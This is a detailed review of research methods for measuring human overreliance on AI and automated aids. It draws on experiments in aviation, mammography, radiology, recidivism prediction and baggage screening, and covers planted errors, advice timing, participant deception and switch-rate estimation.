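F and G both accept 75% of the wrong answers. F rarely checks, while G checks most answers but misses most of the errors. A reminder to check might help F, but G needs sources that are easier to compare with the answer.

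Most research would not distinguish F from G. Blanchard and colleagues classify all 18 studies in their main table as examining reliance, but only six as examining verification and two as examining scepticism. Researchers often try to make people more sceptical and then measure only whether they accept fewer wrong answers. A fall in acceptance could mean that people checked more or that they simply rejected more answers.

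Some experiments observe checking more directly. Zhou and colleagues (2024) had people answer trivia questions and recorded whether they used a language model's answer or chose to look up the question themselves. Liu and colleagues (2026) logged what 77 people did on screen while they solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips with a language model. The researchers had inserted plausible false statements into the model's responses.

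According to the review, participants in Liu's study who relied too much on the model often copied whole paragraphs, skipped the first step of understanding the task and kept returning to the model. Those who relied on it less read the task carefully and searched for information more precisely. Some participants hesitated over a false statement but then accepted it, so a pause after an AI answer is not good evidence that someone checked it.

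General warnings about AI seem to do little to change how people use its advice. Blanchard and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues (2026) in which the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In an experiment by Spearing and colleagues (2025), a message that discredited AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims.

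More specific help looks more promising. Cabrera and colleagues (2023) found that people detected more errors when they had descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail. These descriptions could make checking more efficient by helping people concentrate on the answers most likely to be wrong.

Citing sources may help by making answers easier to check. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when it provided sources. Explanations alone led people to ask fewer follow-up questions and rely more on the answers, right or wrong. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

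Lower reliance on wrong answers doesn't prove that people opened the sources. Seeing the sources might have reminded them that they could check the answer, or the titles alone might have raised doubts. A log of clicks would show who opened a source, though not whether they read the relevant passage or understood that it contradicted the answer.

Self-reports are a poor substitute for such logs. In an experiment on choosing a car, Spatharioti and colleagues (2025) found that people could be more satisfied with a language-model search tool even when their decisions were less accurate. Blanchard and colleagues recommend recording whether people consult sources and revise their answers, and scoring attempted and successful verification separately.

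It is also unclear whether people check an organisation's chatbot less than they check other information. To find out, researchers would need to measure how often people check the chatbot's answers and how often they check a baseline, such as ordinary web search results. A low rate of source clicks alone would not show that the chatbot had made people less careful, since they may rarely verify search results either.

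Outside experiments, people usually discover missing checks only after an error. Blanchard and colleagues cite a public database that, in May 2026, listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations. Courts have penalised lawyers for filing citations that an AI system had invented. Searching for the cited case would normally have exposed the error. The database can't show how often lawyers check AI output, because it leaves out errors they caught before filing and unchecked citations that happened to be correct.

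## Why must the aid make mistakes during a study?

Researchers can log someone's clicks and gaze while an aid is right, but they can't see whether that person would accept a wrong output until the aid gives one. Suppose an aid is right on 80 of 100 trials, and a researcher tests participants only on those 80. Participant A gets 69 right and B gets 72. H, who accepts every output without reading the question, gets all 80 right and looks like the best user of the aid. On the other 20 trials, where the aid is wrong, A would get 6 right, B would get 9 and H would get none.

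### How many errors does a study need?

Only trials where the person starts out right and the aid is wrong count toward RSR. Their expected number is

useful trials = trials × aid's error rate × share of initial answers that are right

Suppose each person completes 20 trials and starts out right on 70% of them, whether or not the aid is right. If the aid is 95% accurate, it makes one error per person on average. The useful trials are those in which the aid is wrong and the person starts out right, and each person completes an average of only 20 × 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.7 of them.

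| Aid's accuracy | Errors per person | Useful trials per person | People with no useful trial | People needed for 100 useful trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 0.7 | 49% | 143 |
| 90% | 2 | 1.4 | 23% | 72 |
| 80% | 4 | 2.8 | 5% | 36 |
| 60% | 8 | 5.6 | 0.1% | 18 |

If the aid is 95% accurate, about half of the participants would give no information about whether wrong advice changes their minds. Researchers can reduce this share to 30% by planting exactly one error in each session instead of leaving the number of errors to chance.

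In practice, the number of useful trials is often lower, because people and aids tend to fail on the same difficult cases. A and B started out right on only 60% of the trials where their aid was wrong. At that rate, the 95% aid would give 0.6 useful trials per person and the 60% aid would give 4.8.

### The price of more errors

The 60% aid gives eight times as many useful trials as the 95% aid, but the two studies would measure how people treat two very different products. Participants are more accurate than the 60% aid and would usually do best to ignore it, whereas they would do best to follow the 95% aid almost always.

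People also change their behaviour as they see more errors. Merritt and colleagues cite research in which people detected more of an automated system's failures when it was less reliable, though still fewer than under manual control. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants saw an AI tool make one, three or five errors in generating diagrams and then bid to use it. The average bid fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. A high error rate will therefore tend to make people look more cautious than they would be with the real product.

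Medical experiments have a related problem, because a researcher who wants to see how readers respond to missed cancers must include many cancers in the test. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, as saying that about 0.4% of women screened in North America have cancer. He adds that people miss more targets as targets become rarer.

In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists read a set of mammograms, half of which showed cancer. They detected 81% of the cancers without AI and 75% with it, compared with 61% in the original screening. The test itself had probably raised the 81% baseline, so the drop to 75% may not show that the aid would do harm in ordinary screening.

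### When the first error comes

Once people have noticed an error, researchers can no longer study how they behave when they have never seen the aid fail. Some experiments therefore save a single error for the end of a long run of correct advice, as Manzey and colleagues did in their first life-support experiment.

This design comes closest to everyday use of a reliable aid, but it gives only one observation per person. In that experiment, 18 of 42 participants (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis, and sampling error alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 28 to 58%. Narrowing that range to 5 points either way would take about 380 people, each with hours of training.

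How long the aid works correctly before it fails also affects the result. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, gave people one automation failure during a 30-minute flight simulation. Among people doing three tasks at once, more noticed the failure if it came in the first 10 minutes than in the last 10. A group that did only the monitoring noticed it equally well in both periods. But a third group, who had a simple watching task, showed the same decline as the first. Tiredness may therefore explain some of the late misses that a researcher would otherwise attribute to trust in the automation.

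Overreliance may depend on how consistent an aid's reliability is, as well as how high it is. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, people using the constant kind were substantially worse at detecting its failures. The difference disappeared when monitoring was their only task, so a short experiment with one task could easily find no complacency.

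An error near the start tends instead to make people more careful with later outputs. Randomising the order avoids favouring either result, but the average then combines people who saw an error on the second trial with people who saw one on the twentieth. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* describes a compromise in which participants judged 24 chest X-rays in three blocks of eight, with two wrong recommendations at random places in each block. Reporting the first error separately from later ones would also help.

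### Which errors should researchers plant?

People catch absurd advice easily, so absurd errors make overreliance look rare. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a simulation in which clinicians received some deliberately unsafe recommendations. One was to sharply increase the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure, when the patient's was already high. Such a test shows whether clinicians stop a dangerous error, which a hospital needs to know, but it provides little evidence of how they handle an error that looks reasonable.

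If a planted rating is only slightly wrong, competent specialists might have chosen it without the aid, and the researchers will count the specialists' own judgment as overreliance.

Planting errors at random also puts many of them on easy cases, where a real aid would seldom fail and people are most likely to object. This makes people look better at catching errors than they would be in practice. An aid's natural errors are more realistic, but they fall mostly on hard cases, where people would often have been wrong without the aid. Using them can therefore make the aid look more harmful than it is.

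The best remedy for unequal difficulty is to rotate the advice, so that some participants see a case with right advice, others see the same case with wrong advice, and a third group sees it with none. Suppose people answer correctly 70% of the time alone, 85% with right advice and 50% with wrong advice. Right advice then raises accuracy by 15 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 20. Without the third group, researchers would know only that accuracy is 35 points higher with right advice than with wrong advice.

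Researchers can't rotate natural errors in this way, because the aid makes the same error on a case every time. They can still compare people with and without the advice. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes a trial in which 22 physicians diagnosed the same 16 written cases. Half of them, chosen at random, also saw an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, which left out the correct diagnosis in 8 of the 16 cases. These errors were natural, but a hospital wouldn't buy an aid that fails half the time.

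Task difficulty may matter less for people's general opinion of an aid. The study with the diagram tool tested the prediction that errors on easy tasks would put people off more than errors on hard ones, and the results did not support it. The study measured what people would pay for the tool, though, so it doesn't show which errors they would have caught.

### The simulated flight task

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared errors in simulated flights with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each completed eight flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to track a moving target, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and watched four gauges.

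Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. The researchers warned these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, missed 6 and gave a wrong instruction for 6.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
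| Events missed, of the 6 about which the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not flag, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Skitka calls these misses omission errors. Neither group received a prompt for these events, so having an aid during the rest of the flight most likely explains the difference.

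Students followed the aid's wrong instructions 65% of the time, and only one student never did. Skitka calls these commission errors. Skitka gives no comparison figure for students without the aid, who had no instructions to follow, but the totals in the table allow an estimate. Those students gave 83.7 correct responses, and subtracting their 71.9 and 5.8 on the other two kinds of event leaves about 6. They therefore seem to have handled nearly all of the six events where the aid was wrong correctly, so the wrong instructions probably caused most of the errors. This estimate is rough because the analyses did not all include the same number of students.

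Skitka and colleagues write that people without the aid outperformed those who had it. Their detailed results show this for the events on which the aid failed, but people with the aid did better over all 100 events. Which group does better overall depends on how many errors the researchers planted. If each group's success rate on each kind of event stayed the same, people with the aid would do worse overall once it failed on more than about 20% of events.

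### Mammogram readers given wrong ratings

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, the standard categories for breast images. Each mammogram had a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 ratings were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the sizes of the groups.

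| Readers' experience | Number of readers | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The study compared the same people's ratings of mammograms with right advice and mammograms with wrong advice. Nobody rated any without advice, which the researchers acknowledged as a limitation, Diagnostic Imaging reported. The 60-point gap in accuracy among inexperienced readers therefore combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. If they would have rated 60% of both sets correctly without advice, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 40 points, but if they would have rated 40% correctly, it lowered it by 20.

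*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, says the experiment has strong internal validity, partly because each reader saw both kinds of advice. That controls for differences between readers, but the two sets of mammograms could still have differed in difficulty. The experience gap is also ambiguous, because very experienced readers may have been better at resisting wrong advice or may have known the right rating more often.

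The review also notes that the ten correct ratings at the start served to establish the AI's credibility. The 30% error rate in the main set then gave readers reason to lose that confidence, so the first design choice raises the estimate of overreliance and the second lowers it.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment by Pesapane and colleagues. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart, first without AI, then with an AI's ratings, and then with both the ratings and heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI. The researchers had secretly moved 30% of the ratings by one category. Readers followed the altered rating 126 times out of 360 (35%) without heatmaps and 63 times (17.5%) with them. These totals combine trials where the advice came before the reader's own assessment with trials where it came after.

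Readers can easily be one category off when rating a mammogram alone, so some of the 35% may have been their own errors. The unaided readings can be used to check how often the same reader had already given the same wrong rating. It is hard to credit the heatmaps with the whole improvement, because every reader got them last, after seeing each mammogram twice and working with an AI that was often wrong.

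### A commercial system's own mistakes

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used real errors made by a commercial AI. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms first without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The researchers chose 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 healthy cases that it had marked as suspicious. The AI had judged the other 32 cases correctly.

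For cancers that the AI had missed, readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. For healthy cases that it had falsely marked, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. The AI's failure to mark these cancers seems to have misled these readers badly, while its false marks did not.

Each reader read the same images with and without AI, so neither skill nor difficulty can explain the change. But everyone read without AI first. In the second round they missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women, which would also happen if they had simply become less willing to recall patients. A second group that read twice without AI would show how much of the change came from the AI. Two thirds of the cases were cancers, so the 71% may also be higher than these readers would achieve in ordinary screening.

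Readers may not have taken the AI's marks as advice to recall in every "false positive" case. The AI marked any area it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy case with marks scored at 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had wrongly chosen recall for this case without AI, but only two did so with it. A reader might reasonably take a low score beside a mark as reassurance.

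Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the readers had little previous experience using AI. They might have responded differently when it flagged nothing if they had spent months seeing which cancers it tends to miss.

Less experienced readers of medical scans seem easier to mislead with false findings. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes an experiment in which nine readers checked 20 scans for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's blood vessels, with and without AI. When the AI marked a bulge that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 23% of the scans unremarkable, down from 63% without AI. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. The AI's marks probably caused the drops, because the readers judged the same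 scans with and without AI, but each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

Together with the flight task, these results suggest that novices may be most vulnerable to false advice, and experts to problems the aid misses. Skitka's students were misled more often when the aid gave a wrong instruction than when it failed to flag a problem, while the experienced mammogram readers had trouble only when it failed to flag one. The tasks differ too much to settle the question, but a study that includes only one kind of error could easily make a group look safe when it is vulnerable to the other kind.

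### Predictions from a biased model

Errors that follow a pattern are more realistic than errors scattered at random. Jabbour and colleagues used patterned errors in a 2023 experiment with 457 hospital clinicians. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the clinicians read descriptions of real patients with respiratory failure. An AI rated whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or a chronic lung disease. The researchers had trained some models to be biased, including one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or older.

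Clinicians were right about 73% of the time on their own. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. A random half of the clinicians saw a heatmap of the areas of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. Heatmaps increased the benefit of the standard model to 4.4 points, but did not help clinicians regain the accuracy they lost with the biased models, even when the heatmaps highlighted something irrelevant such as low bone density.

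McKnight's Senior Living reports that the clinicians judged two of the nine cases without AI. These cases provide a baseline, so this experiment, unlike the one by Dratsch and colleagues, can separate the harm of bad advice from the benefit of good advice. The 11.3 points are a fair estimate of the harm if the cases with and without AI were equally difficult.

Clinicians probably had little chance to notice the pattern because they saw so few cases. Someone who used a biased model for months might realise that it diagnoses pneumonia in almost every elderly patient, or might get used to this and start making the same mistake.

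### Fake threats in real baggage

Security services test screeners during ordinary work with a method called threat image projection. Software inserts the image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray picture of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds or fails to respond, a message reveals that the item was fictional. This lets supervisors score screeners on threats they might otherwise never see in their careers.

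Spreading the tests over ordinary work also lets researchers collect enough responses to rare errors for a precise estimate. Suppose the software adds a fake threat to 1 bag in 100 and a screener examines 1,000 bags a week. After 20 weeks, the screener has been shown 200 fake threats. If they found 80% of them, the margin of error is less than 6 percentage points either way. A laboratory session of 20 trials would give a wider margin.

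When a screener misses a fake threat inserted into an X-ray image, the miss shows overreliance only if an aid contributed to it. Some X-ray machines automatically draw a frame around suspicious objects. To measure reliance on these frames, researchers could insert fake threats without frames and compare how often screeners find them with automatic detection on and off.

The scores probably overstate how well screeners would do with a real bomb. Fake threats make targets more common, which in itself reduces misses. Regular feedback reminds screeners that another test may come at any time. If the software reuses a small set of images or blends them in poorly, screeners can also learn to recognise the fakes.

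In medicine, a planted case is much safer than a false output about a real patient. A hospital could add an old mammogram with a known cancer to a radiologist's queue and withhold the AI's mark, because nobody's treatment would depend on the answer. Changing the AI's rating for a patient who is waiting for a result could lead to a missed cancer if the correction came late or not at all.

### Deceiving participants and correcting them afterwards

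Some researchers only withhold information. Skitka told students that the aid would sometimes fail but didn't say when. Others tell participants something false, for example that an AI produced ratings the researchers chose themselves. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, of which 15 used an actual AI and 7 used a simulated one.

Full disclosure would change the behaviour researchers want to measure. In a second flight experiment, Skitka explained to some students that people tend to follow wrong instructions from automated aids and to miss what the aids miss. These students followed 2.59 of 6 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 among students with the usual training. The explanation did not reduce the number of events they missed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which 175 students classified tissue samples for an invented disease.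 Some read that the aid was wrong 20% of the time, some read that it was right 80% of the time, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. According to the study's full title, warning people about errors made them less likely to acquire the AI's bias.

A researcher can often tell participants truthfully that some outputs will be wrong without saying how many or which. Skitka's students knew that the aid was fallible and still made many errors, so overreliance can still be measured after such a warning. The warning avoids a false statement, but the resulting estimate of overreliance is probably too low for products that come without one.

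The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception only if the value of the research justifies it and no effective nondeceptive alternative is feasible. Researchers must explain the deception as early as they can, preferably when participation ends, and let participants withdraw their data. The rules also matter when researchers hide a study's purpose rather than an error. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, did not tell physicians about a secondary aim when obtaining their consent.

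Telling participants only that "some of the advice was wrong" is a poor correction, because they may go home believing a false claim about a drug or a disease. They need to know which outputs were wrong and what the right answers were. Radiologists also need to know that the researchers created the errors, or they may distrust a real product because of mistakes it never made. If participants lost a bonus by following the planted errors, it seems fair to pay it anyway.

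Researchers have a reason to delay telling participants about the planted errors: students and colleagues talk, and later participants who expect errors will check more than they otherwise would. But the delay leaves earlier participants with false information for longer. This matters less when the study uses invented diseases or fictional bags, because a participant who believes a false claim about them can do little harm with it.

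## Should people answer before they see the advice?

Researchers must decide when participants see the aid's advice. With sequential advice, as in the judge-advisor design, participants answer, see the advice, and may then revise their answer. With concurrent advice, they see the case and the advice together and answer once.

To calculate the switch rate, RAIR or RSR, a researcher needs each participant's initial answer, which participants give before they see sequential advice. With concurrent advice, the researcher could not tell which mistakes participants A and B would have made without it.

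Concurrent advice is closer to how many products work. A radiologist who opens a scan with the AI's marks already on it never records an unaided opinion. If giving an opinion first changes how people treat advice, results from sequential experiments may not apply to such products.

Asking people to answer before they see the advice could change their behaviour in two ways. They may study the case more carefully, which should help them reject wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. Or they may become attached to their answer and defend it, which should make them reject more advice, both right and wrong. Showing the advice with the case instead risks anchoring, where people start from the first figure they see and adjust it too little.

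### Predicting re-arrest

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, varied when people saw the advice in an online experiment with 531 participants. Participants read short profiles of offenders sentenced in Pennsylvania. They estimated each offender's chance of re-arrest within three years and predicted whether it would happen. They judged the first 14 offenders without an aid and learned what had happened to each. For the next 25, they saw a statistical model's percentage estimate of the risk but did not learn the outcome. About half the participants saw this estimate together with the profile, and the rest saw it after answering. The model's yes-or-no predictions, which participants did not see, were right about 66% of the time.

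| | Advice shown at once | Answered first, before the advice | Answered first, after the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no predictions that were right | 57.4% | – | 57.6% |
| Yes-or-no predictions that matched the aid's | 65.4% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| Average distance from the aid's risk estimate, in percentage points | 16.1 | 18.8 | 13.3 |

Whether people answered before or after seeing the aid's estimate made no clear difference to accuracy or to how often their yes-or-no predictions matched the aid's. People who answered first ended up closer to the estimate than those who saw it at once, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people had anchored on it.

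One possible reason is that people who are asked to reconsider their estimate while seeing another one feel invited to move toward the other one. People who answered first also said they had revised 59% of their risk estimates because of the aid, compared with 36% among the others. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that recording a first answer may have made them more aware of the aid's influence.

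Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment by comparing each group with a rational decision-maker who always follows the better of the person and the aid. This baseline score was slightly higher for the group that saw the advice at once, so equal accuracy was a slightly worse result for that group. People who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. On this analysis, asking first brought the amount of reliance closer to the ideal but didn't help people recognise which advice to follow.

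Adjusting for the baseline is reasonable because participants saw different offenders, and the aid may have done better on one group's cases by chance. But people who saw the advice from the start never judged those 25 offenders without it. Their benchmark therefore depends on an estimate of what they would have said, and an error in that estimate could produce a small difference between the groups.

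### Reading X-rays of dogs

Experts responded differently to the order. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 findings, or signs of disease. An AI gave its confidence in every finding and flagged those at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's ratings and flags from the start, and eight saw them only after giving their own answers.

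| | Advice shown at once | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the aid | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that the radiologist reported | 71% | 65% |
| Final answers that were right | 91% | 90% |
| Right answers when the aid was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Right answers when the aid was wrong* | 62% | 66% |

*Only findings on which the lead radiologist's classification implied that experts would mostly agree.

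The high agreement rates are weak evidence of the AI's influence. The AI flagged only 11% of the findings, so a radiologist who reported nothing on any X-ray would have matched it 89% of the time. The difference on flagged findings is more informative, and it suggests that radiologists who answered first were less willing to accept what the AI had found.

In the bottom two rows, radiologists who answered before seeing the advice seem to have resisted it whether it was right or wrong. This is better explained by attachment to a first answer than by more careful study. The evidence is weak, though, because there were so few radiologists that the four-point difference on wrong advice could easily be due to chance.

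Radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's answers. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched roughly 5% of the time. Inconvenience may explain this as much as confidence in their own answers, because they had to go back over a form with 33 completed answers. Answering first did not noticeably lengthen the work, but the radiologists' speeds varied so much that the experiment could have missed a real difference.

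The order mattered mainly for findings that were not urgent. When the AI flagged one of these, radiologists reported it 76% of the time if they saw the flag from the start and 65% if they had answered first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. The researchers decided on this comparison after seeing the main results, so the result needs to be tested again.

They also estimated the flag's influence without an initial answer. A finding that the AI rates at 61% should look much like one it rates at 59%, but only the first gets a flag, so a sudden jump in reporting at 60% is probably due to the flag. The estimated jump was 24 percentage points when radiologists saw the flags from the start and 11 points when they answered before seeing them.

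The second figure is surprisingly large. Radiologists who answered first accepted only 47 flags that contradicted them, or about 4% of all the flags they saw. Unless those 47 were mostly just above the threshold, part of the 11-point jump must have another cause, such as chance or a curved relationship that the statistical model treated as straight. The method also measures the flag's effect only near the threshold and misses any influence of the confidence score itself.

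### Is it the commitment that matters?

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, treated answering first as one of several ways to make people think. In their online experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and picked a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. Some had no aid. Others immediately saw suggestions from a simulated AI with an explanation, in some cases with a warning when the AI was unsure. The remaining participants had one of three designs meant to interrupt quick acceptance:

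- they answered first and could then revise their answer
- they waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion
- they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button

Together, the three designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion immediately, but did not eliminate it. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work.

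The combined result does not show how much answering first contributed. Comparing answering first with the 30-second wait would help, because both delay the advice but only answering first requires people to commit to an answer. If waiting worked just as well, the benefit would more likely come from having time to think than from the commitment.

People may also form an opinion even if nobody asks for it. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2011), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, had students estimate the calories in foods using other people's estimates. In the first experiment, 34 students knew the food, gave their own estimate and then saw five other people's estimates. Another 33 saw six estimates for a food identified only by a letter, so they could not form their own opinion.

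The students who didn't know the food were more accurate, missing by 66 calories on average, compared with 76 for those who did. Students who knew the food were more confident, and they kept their initial estimate 52.5% of the time, even though a simple average of the six numbers would have missed by only 55 calories.

In a second experiment with 89 students, the researchers did not ask anyone for an initial estimate. Students who knew the food were again less accurate, missing by 76 calories compared with 66 for the others. Knowing what the question was about seems to have been enough to make people favour their own view. If so, people given concurrent advice still form an initial opinion, but it goes unrecorded. However, the comparison between the two experiments is indirect, because the researchers did not randomly assign students to give an initial estimate or skip it.

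The students benefited from not knowing what the food was because their advice came from several people who were about as good at the task as they were. A doctor who ignored the patient and averaged the opinions of weaker advisors would probably do worse.

### Where the experiments conflict

Having people answer before they saw the advice brought their risk estimates closer to the aid's in the re-arrest experiment, but it seems to have made radiologists follow the AI less. Results differ even between experiments on similar tasks. Fogliato and colleagues found almost no difference in their own experiment, but they report that Green and Chen found in 2019 that people predicted risk more accurately if they recorded a prediction first.

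The type of answer may explain part of the conflict. People can easily move a risk estimate by a few points without admitting that they were wrong, but changing a diagnosis from "absent" to "present" requires that admission. In the re-arrest experiment, asking first affected the risk estimates but not the yes-or-no predictions. Expertise could also matter, since radiologists have more reason to trust their first answer than people guessing about strangers. No experiment here varied these factors separately, so researchers cannot predict the result with concurrent advice by subtracting a standard amount from a sequential result.

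### Comparing people with and without advice

Researchers who want to study concurrent advice can estimate its influence from a separate group that never sees it. Suppose 100 people read a hotel review without advice and 40 call it fake. Another 100 read it together with an aid's verdict of "fake", and 55 call it fake. About 60 people in the second group would have disagreed with the aid on their own, and 15 more than expected gave its answer. The estimated switch rate is 15 / 60 = 25%. In general,

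estimated switch rate = (agreement with advice − agreement without advice) / (1 − agreement without advice)

The method assumes that the two groups would have given similar answers without advice, which random assignment makes likely in large groups. It also assumes that nobody changes an answer that the aid confirms. If 5 of the 40 people who already agreed with the aid changed their minds, 20 others must have switched to the aid's answer to reach the total of 55, so the true switch rate would be 20 / 60 = 33%.

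In the re-arrest experiment, the formula gives a much lower switch rate than the observed one. Among people who answered first, the match with the aid rose from 61.7% to 65.4%, so the formula gives a switch rate of 3.7 / 38.3 = 10%. But these people changed 10.2% of their yes-or-no predictions. For the match to rise by only 3.7 points, about 7% of all predictions must have changed to the aid's answer and about 3% away from it. The observed switch rate was therefore about 7 / 38.3 = 18%.

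The lower figure is not necessarily worse, because the observed rate of 18% includes any changes people would have made without advice. The formula measures the net effect of advice on a group's answers, while the observed rate measures how often individuals moved toward the aid's advice.

Berger and colleagues used this method for the hotel, beer and book reviews and the news headlines among their data sets. They calculated a rate for each case, then averaged the rates separately for right and wrong advice. They treated rates below zero or above 1 as movement away from the advice and set them to zero. They also set the rate to zero when everyone without advice already agreed with the aid, leaving nobody who could switch to its answer. The formula above cannot give a value above 1, because no more people can switch than disagreed. Such a value can arise only if the change is calculated without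 regard to its direction.

These rules can bias the average in either direction. A case on which nobody could have switched provides no information about switching, so counting it as zero makes people look more reluctant to follow advice than they are. Replacing negative values with zero makes people look more receptive than they are, because it removes chance differences below zero but keeps those above it.

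The second bias can be large when few people judge each case. In the hotel-review data, about five people judged each review in each condition. If half of all people would agree with the aid anyway and the advice had no effect, these rules would still produce an average switch rate of about 19% with two groups of five. Adding up the changes across all cases before dividing by the total room to move would avoid most of this problem. Chance matters less in the other three data sets, which had many more people per case.

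Even a precise estimate describes only the group. A rate of 25% could mean that everyone switches a quarter of the time or that a quarter of people always switch.

### Using the same person's earlier answers

To get an unaided answer from each person, researchers can have people judge all the cases without advice before they judge them again with it, as in the mammogram experiment by Taib and colleagues. In one experiment that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, 21 doctors classified growths in 504 video clips of colonoscopies. They first worked without the AI's diagnoses and then, at least two weeks later, classified the same clips with the diagnoses shown alongside. By then they had probably forgotten most of their earlier answers and had less reason to defend them.

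This method assumes that the earlier answer is what the person would say now without the aid, but people are not perfectly consistent. Suppose a doctor ignores the aid and gives a different answer 10% of the time when seeing a clip again. With two possible answers, the doctor will seem to have switched to the aid on about 10% of disagreements, and probably more, because disagreements tend to occur on difficult clips. Practice and tiredness can also change answers between passes.

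A control group that answers the same questions twice without advice would show how many answers to expect to change anyway. Randomizing whether people first answer with or without advice would help balance the effects of practice, but those who start with the advice may remember it when they later work alone.

### Inferring hidden reliance with a model

A statistical model can estimate reliance even if nobody has judged the same case both ways. It treats the unaided answer as a hidden quantity and infers it from how well the person does on similar cases without advice. In the simplest version, the person adopts the aid's answer with probability r and otherwise gives their own, which is right with probability p. On a two-option task,

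chance of a right final answer when the aid is right = r + (1 − r) × p

chance of a right final answer when the aid is wrong = (1 − r) × p

Suppose someone working alone is right 70% of the time. With advice, they are right 85% of the time when the aid is right and 35% of the time when it is wrong. Both equations give r = 0.5, so the person seems to follow the aid half the time, whether or not it is right. If the equations gave different values, the person would seem to tell right advice from wrong to some extent.

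The shared data show how this simple version can go wrong. Suppose A and B had seen the advice at once and given the same final answers. A researcher who knew only that both were right on 70% of similar cases without advice would get these estimates:

| | Switches to right advice, actual | Switches to right advice, estimated | Switches to wrong advice, actual | Switches to wrong advice, estimated |
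|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 54% | 50% | 57% |
| B | 64% | 67% | 25% | 36% |

The model overestimates how often both follow wrong advice because it assumes they would be right equally often without the aid, whether the aid was right or wrong. Working alone, they were right on 58 of the 80 trials where the aid was right (73%) but on only 12 of the 20 where it was wrong (60%). The model therefore attributes to the aid mistakes they would have made anyway.

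A more elaborate model can estimate the difficulty of each case from other people's unaided answers and let r depend on the aid's confidence, but it still requires an assumption about how people use advice. The simple model assumes that they either copy it or ignore it. Someone who sees the aid's answer, looks again and finds the right answer for themselves will therefore appear to have copied it.

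Researchers can partly test such a model using data from a sequential experiment. They hide the initial answers from the model and compare its estimates with the switches people actually made. The model could pass this test and still be inaccurate for concurrent advice, because people may use advice differently when they have not answered first.

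## How is overreliance measured when the aid is a chatbot?

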